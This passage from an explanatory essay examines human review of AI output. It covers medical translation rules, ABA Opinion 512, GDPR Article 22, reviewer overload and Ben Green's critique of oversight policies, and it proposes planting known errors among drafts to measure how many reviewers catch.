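The third condition depends on someone recognizing difficult language in advance, which is unreliable when difficulty concordance is low. The second condition, which concerns accuracy, covers some of the text that the third misses. For example, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain is neither complex nor figurative, but a hospital would struggle to argue that accuracy was unimportant.

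The rule also sets qualifications for the reviewer. The physicians who judged Chinese translations without knowing Chinese would not qualify, even with a back-translation. This restriction is sensible because a person who reads both languages can see what the translation lost. However, the rule does not establish how many errors qualified translators catch, and they may miss some when correcting fluent text quickly.

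The Department of Health and Human Services adopted the requirement because it feared translation errors. Slator, a trade publication for the translation industry, quotes the department's earlier warning that some automatic translation could cause "very serious misunderstandings" in medical documents. Newer systems may need less correction in some languages, but the rule has no exception for systems that do well in tests.

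Waiting for a translator can also be a problem, because a reviewed sheet may not be ready when a patient leaves the emergency department at two in the morning. The regulation lets an unqualified adult interpret temporarily in an emergency but has no similar exception for written translations. The hospital cannot simply withhold the sheet either, since language help must be timely as well as accurate.

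The current rule took effect on 5 July 2024, according to the translation company Dynamic Language, and was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), from the health policy organization KFF, describes a new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law against discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Under this rule, the department will no longer treat a policy's unequal effects as discrimination under Title VI. The translation requirement is a direct duty and does not depend on proving unequal effects. But it is based on the ban on national-origin discrimination, so a narrower reading of that ban could weaken it in practice.

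The requirement also may not cover every use of a chatbot. It clearly covers a model that translates an English discharge sheet into Spanish. But if a patient writes in Spanish and the model answers in Spanish, there is arguably no translation to review, although the model could misinterpret her message just as badly.

### A lawyer's duty to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer must understand a tool's limits and check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, she must check that the citations are real and the arguments are not misleading. The opinion is advice on model rules, and state authorities adopt and enforce the binding versions. Judges can also punish lawyers under the courts' own rules, as one did in *Mata v. Avianca*, where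 lawyers cited invented cases.

The opinion does not always require full review. If a lawyer needs summaries of many long contracts, she can read some of the contracts and compare them with the tool's summaries. If those summaries are accurate, she may not need to read the rest. This ties the amount of review to a measured error rate, which neither Article 14 nor the translation rule does. The sample has to be large enough, because even twenty accurate summaries out of twenty are compatible with an error rate of almost 14%.

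The Mondaq commentary supports holding the lawyer responsible, not the tool, but warns that lawyers have less time to check their work because clients expect lower fees from firms that use AI, so each lawyer takes on more of it. People who represent themselves do not have this professional responsibility.

### Reasons for review apart from catching errors

Many people would object to letting a model reject asylum claims on its own, even if it made fewer mistakes than the official it replaced and human reviewers caught none of the mistakes it did make. They might want a person to take responsibility for the decision, hear an appeal against it, or give reasons for it. Each of these calls for a different kind of supervision.

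A company can be held responsible for a language model's output even if no one reads it. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for an answer from its chatbot that no employee had seen. A company that has to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them in whatever way works best, which may be using a better model rather than a human reader. The case for holding a named person responsible is stronger when money cannot repair the damage, or when that person can lose a license, as a lawyer can.

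A right to contest a decision requires a person who can reverse it, but that person can become involved after it is made. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. When the exception for contracts or consent applies, they can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to a credit agency's automated score on which lenders relied heavily, so an organization cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last formal step. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

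California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is based on a similar idea, but it requires a person to take part before the worker loses the job.

Letting people contest a decision can also reveal errors that a reviewer would miss. The Pashto speaker whose "I" became "we" in translation knew what she had said, but an official who couldn't read Pashto would have had no reason to doubt the English version.

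The duty to give reasons is harder to satisfy with a model, because a model can write plausible reasons for almost any outcome, and they may not be what produced it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, although the rules that classify those systems do not apply until December 2027. An official who signs a model's reasons must be ready to defend them, and she cannot do that honestly without considering the case herself. This is probably the strongest argument for review before release that does not depend on detection rates, but it applies only to decisions about particular people, not to a chatbot's answers to general factual questions.

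### Blame without control

Making a person responsible does little good if she has no real control over the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. A physician could end up in this position if her hospital's software adds a statement to each message that she reviewed it, whether or not she had time to.

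Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes how overload can make review nominal. Let V be the number of outputs that need review, L the time that each one takes to check properly, and C the time that reviewers have. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

If 300 court filings arrive in a week and each takes 20 minutes to check, the clerks need 100 hours. If they have only 40 hours, they must either leave 60% of the filings unchecked or rush all of them. If filings grow by 30% a year, hiring enough clerks to double capacity delays the overload by only about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3).

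Naito assumes these growth rates and has not measured them. But there is evidence that time pressure weakens review. Patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Naito expects lasting overload mainly where anyone can submit material, as in courts and patent offices. A hospital has more control over its caseload and may be able to keep up.

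Elish's objection applies when reviewers have responsibility without time or authority, and a law can address both. Article 14 requires that overseers can override the system, and Article 26 requires deployers to give them the authority to do so. Lawmakers can also make the organization liable, since it decides how many drafts each person must approve. Naito would limit how much material enters review, which would protect reviewers' time but make people wait longer for a decision.

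### Evidence before deployment

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies assign them. He also argued that the policies can legitimize flawed systems. An agency can answer critics of a bad algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if the official nearly always follows the algorithm.

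A defender of the AI Act could reply that high-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy and data quality, and that the human oversight required by Article 14 is meant especially for the risks that remain. A provider therefore cannot lawfully offer an overseer as a substitute for an accurate system. This answers part of Green's second objection but not the first, because Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

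Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review before deployment. He was writing about government algorithms, but a clinic could apply the same test to draft replies. It could plant 50 known errors among ordinary drafts and count how many the nurses correct. A score of 45 would be fairly good evidence that their true correction rate is above 80%, because nurses with a rate of 80% would score 45 or more less than 5% of the time.

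The test would have to include missed hints as well as wrong doses and take place during normal shifts, with errors about as rare as usual. At one error in 100 drafts, 50 errors would require 5,000 drafts. Before the replies reached patients, the clinic would also have to remove any planted errors that the nurses missed. The test would be expensive, and a new model might make different mistakes and require another one. Utah's prescription pilot follows part of Green's approach by reducing review in stages, but its published results do not include a detection rate.
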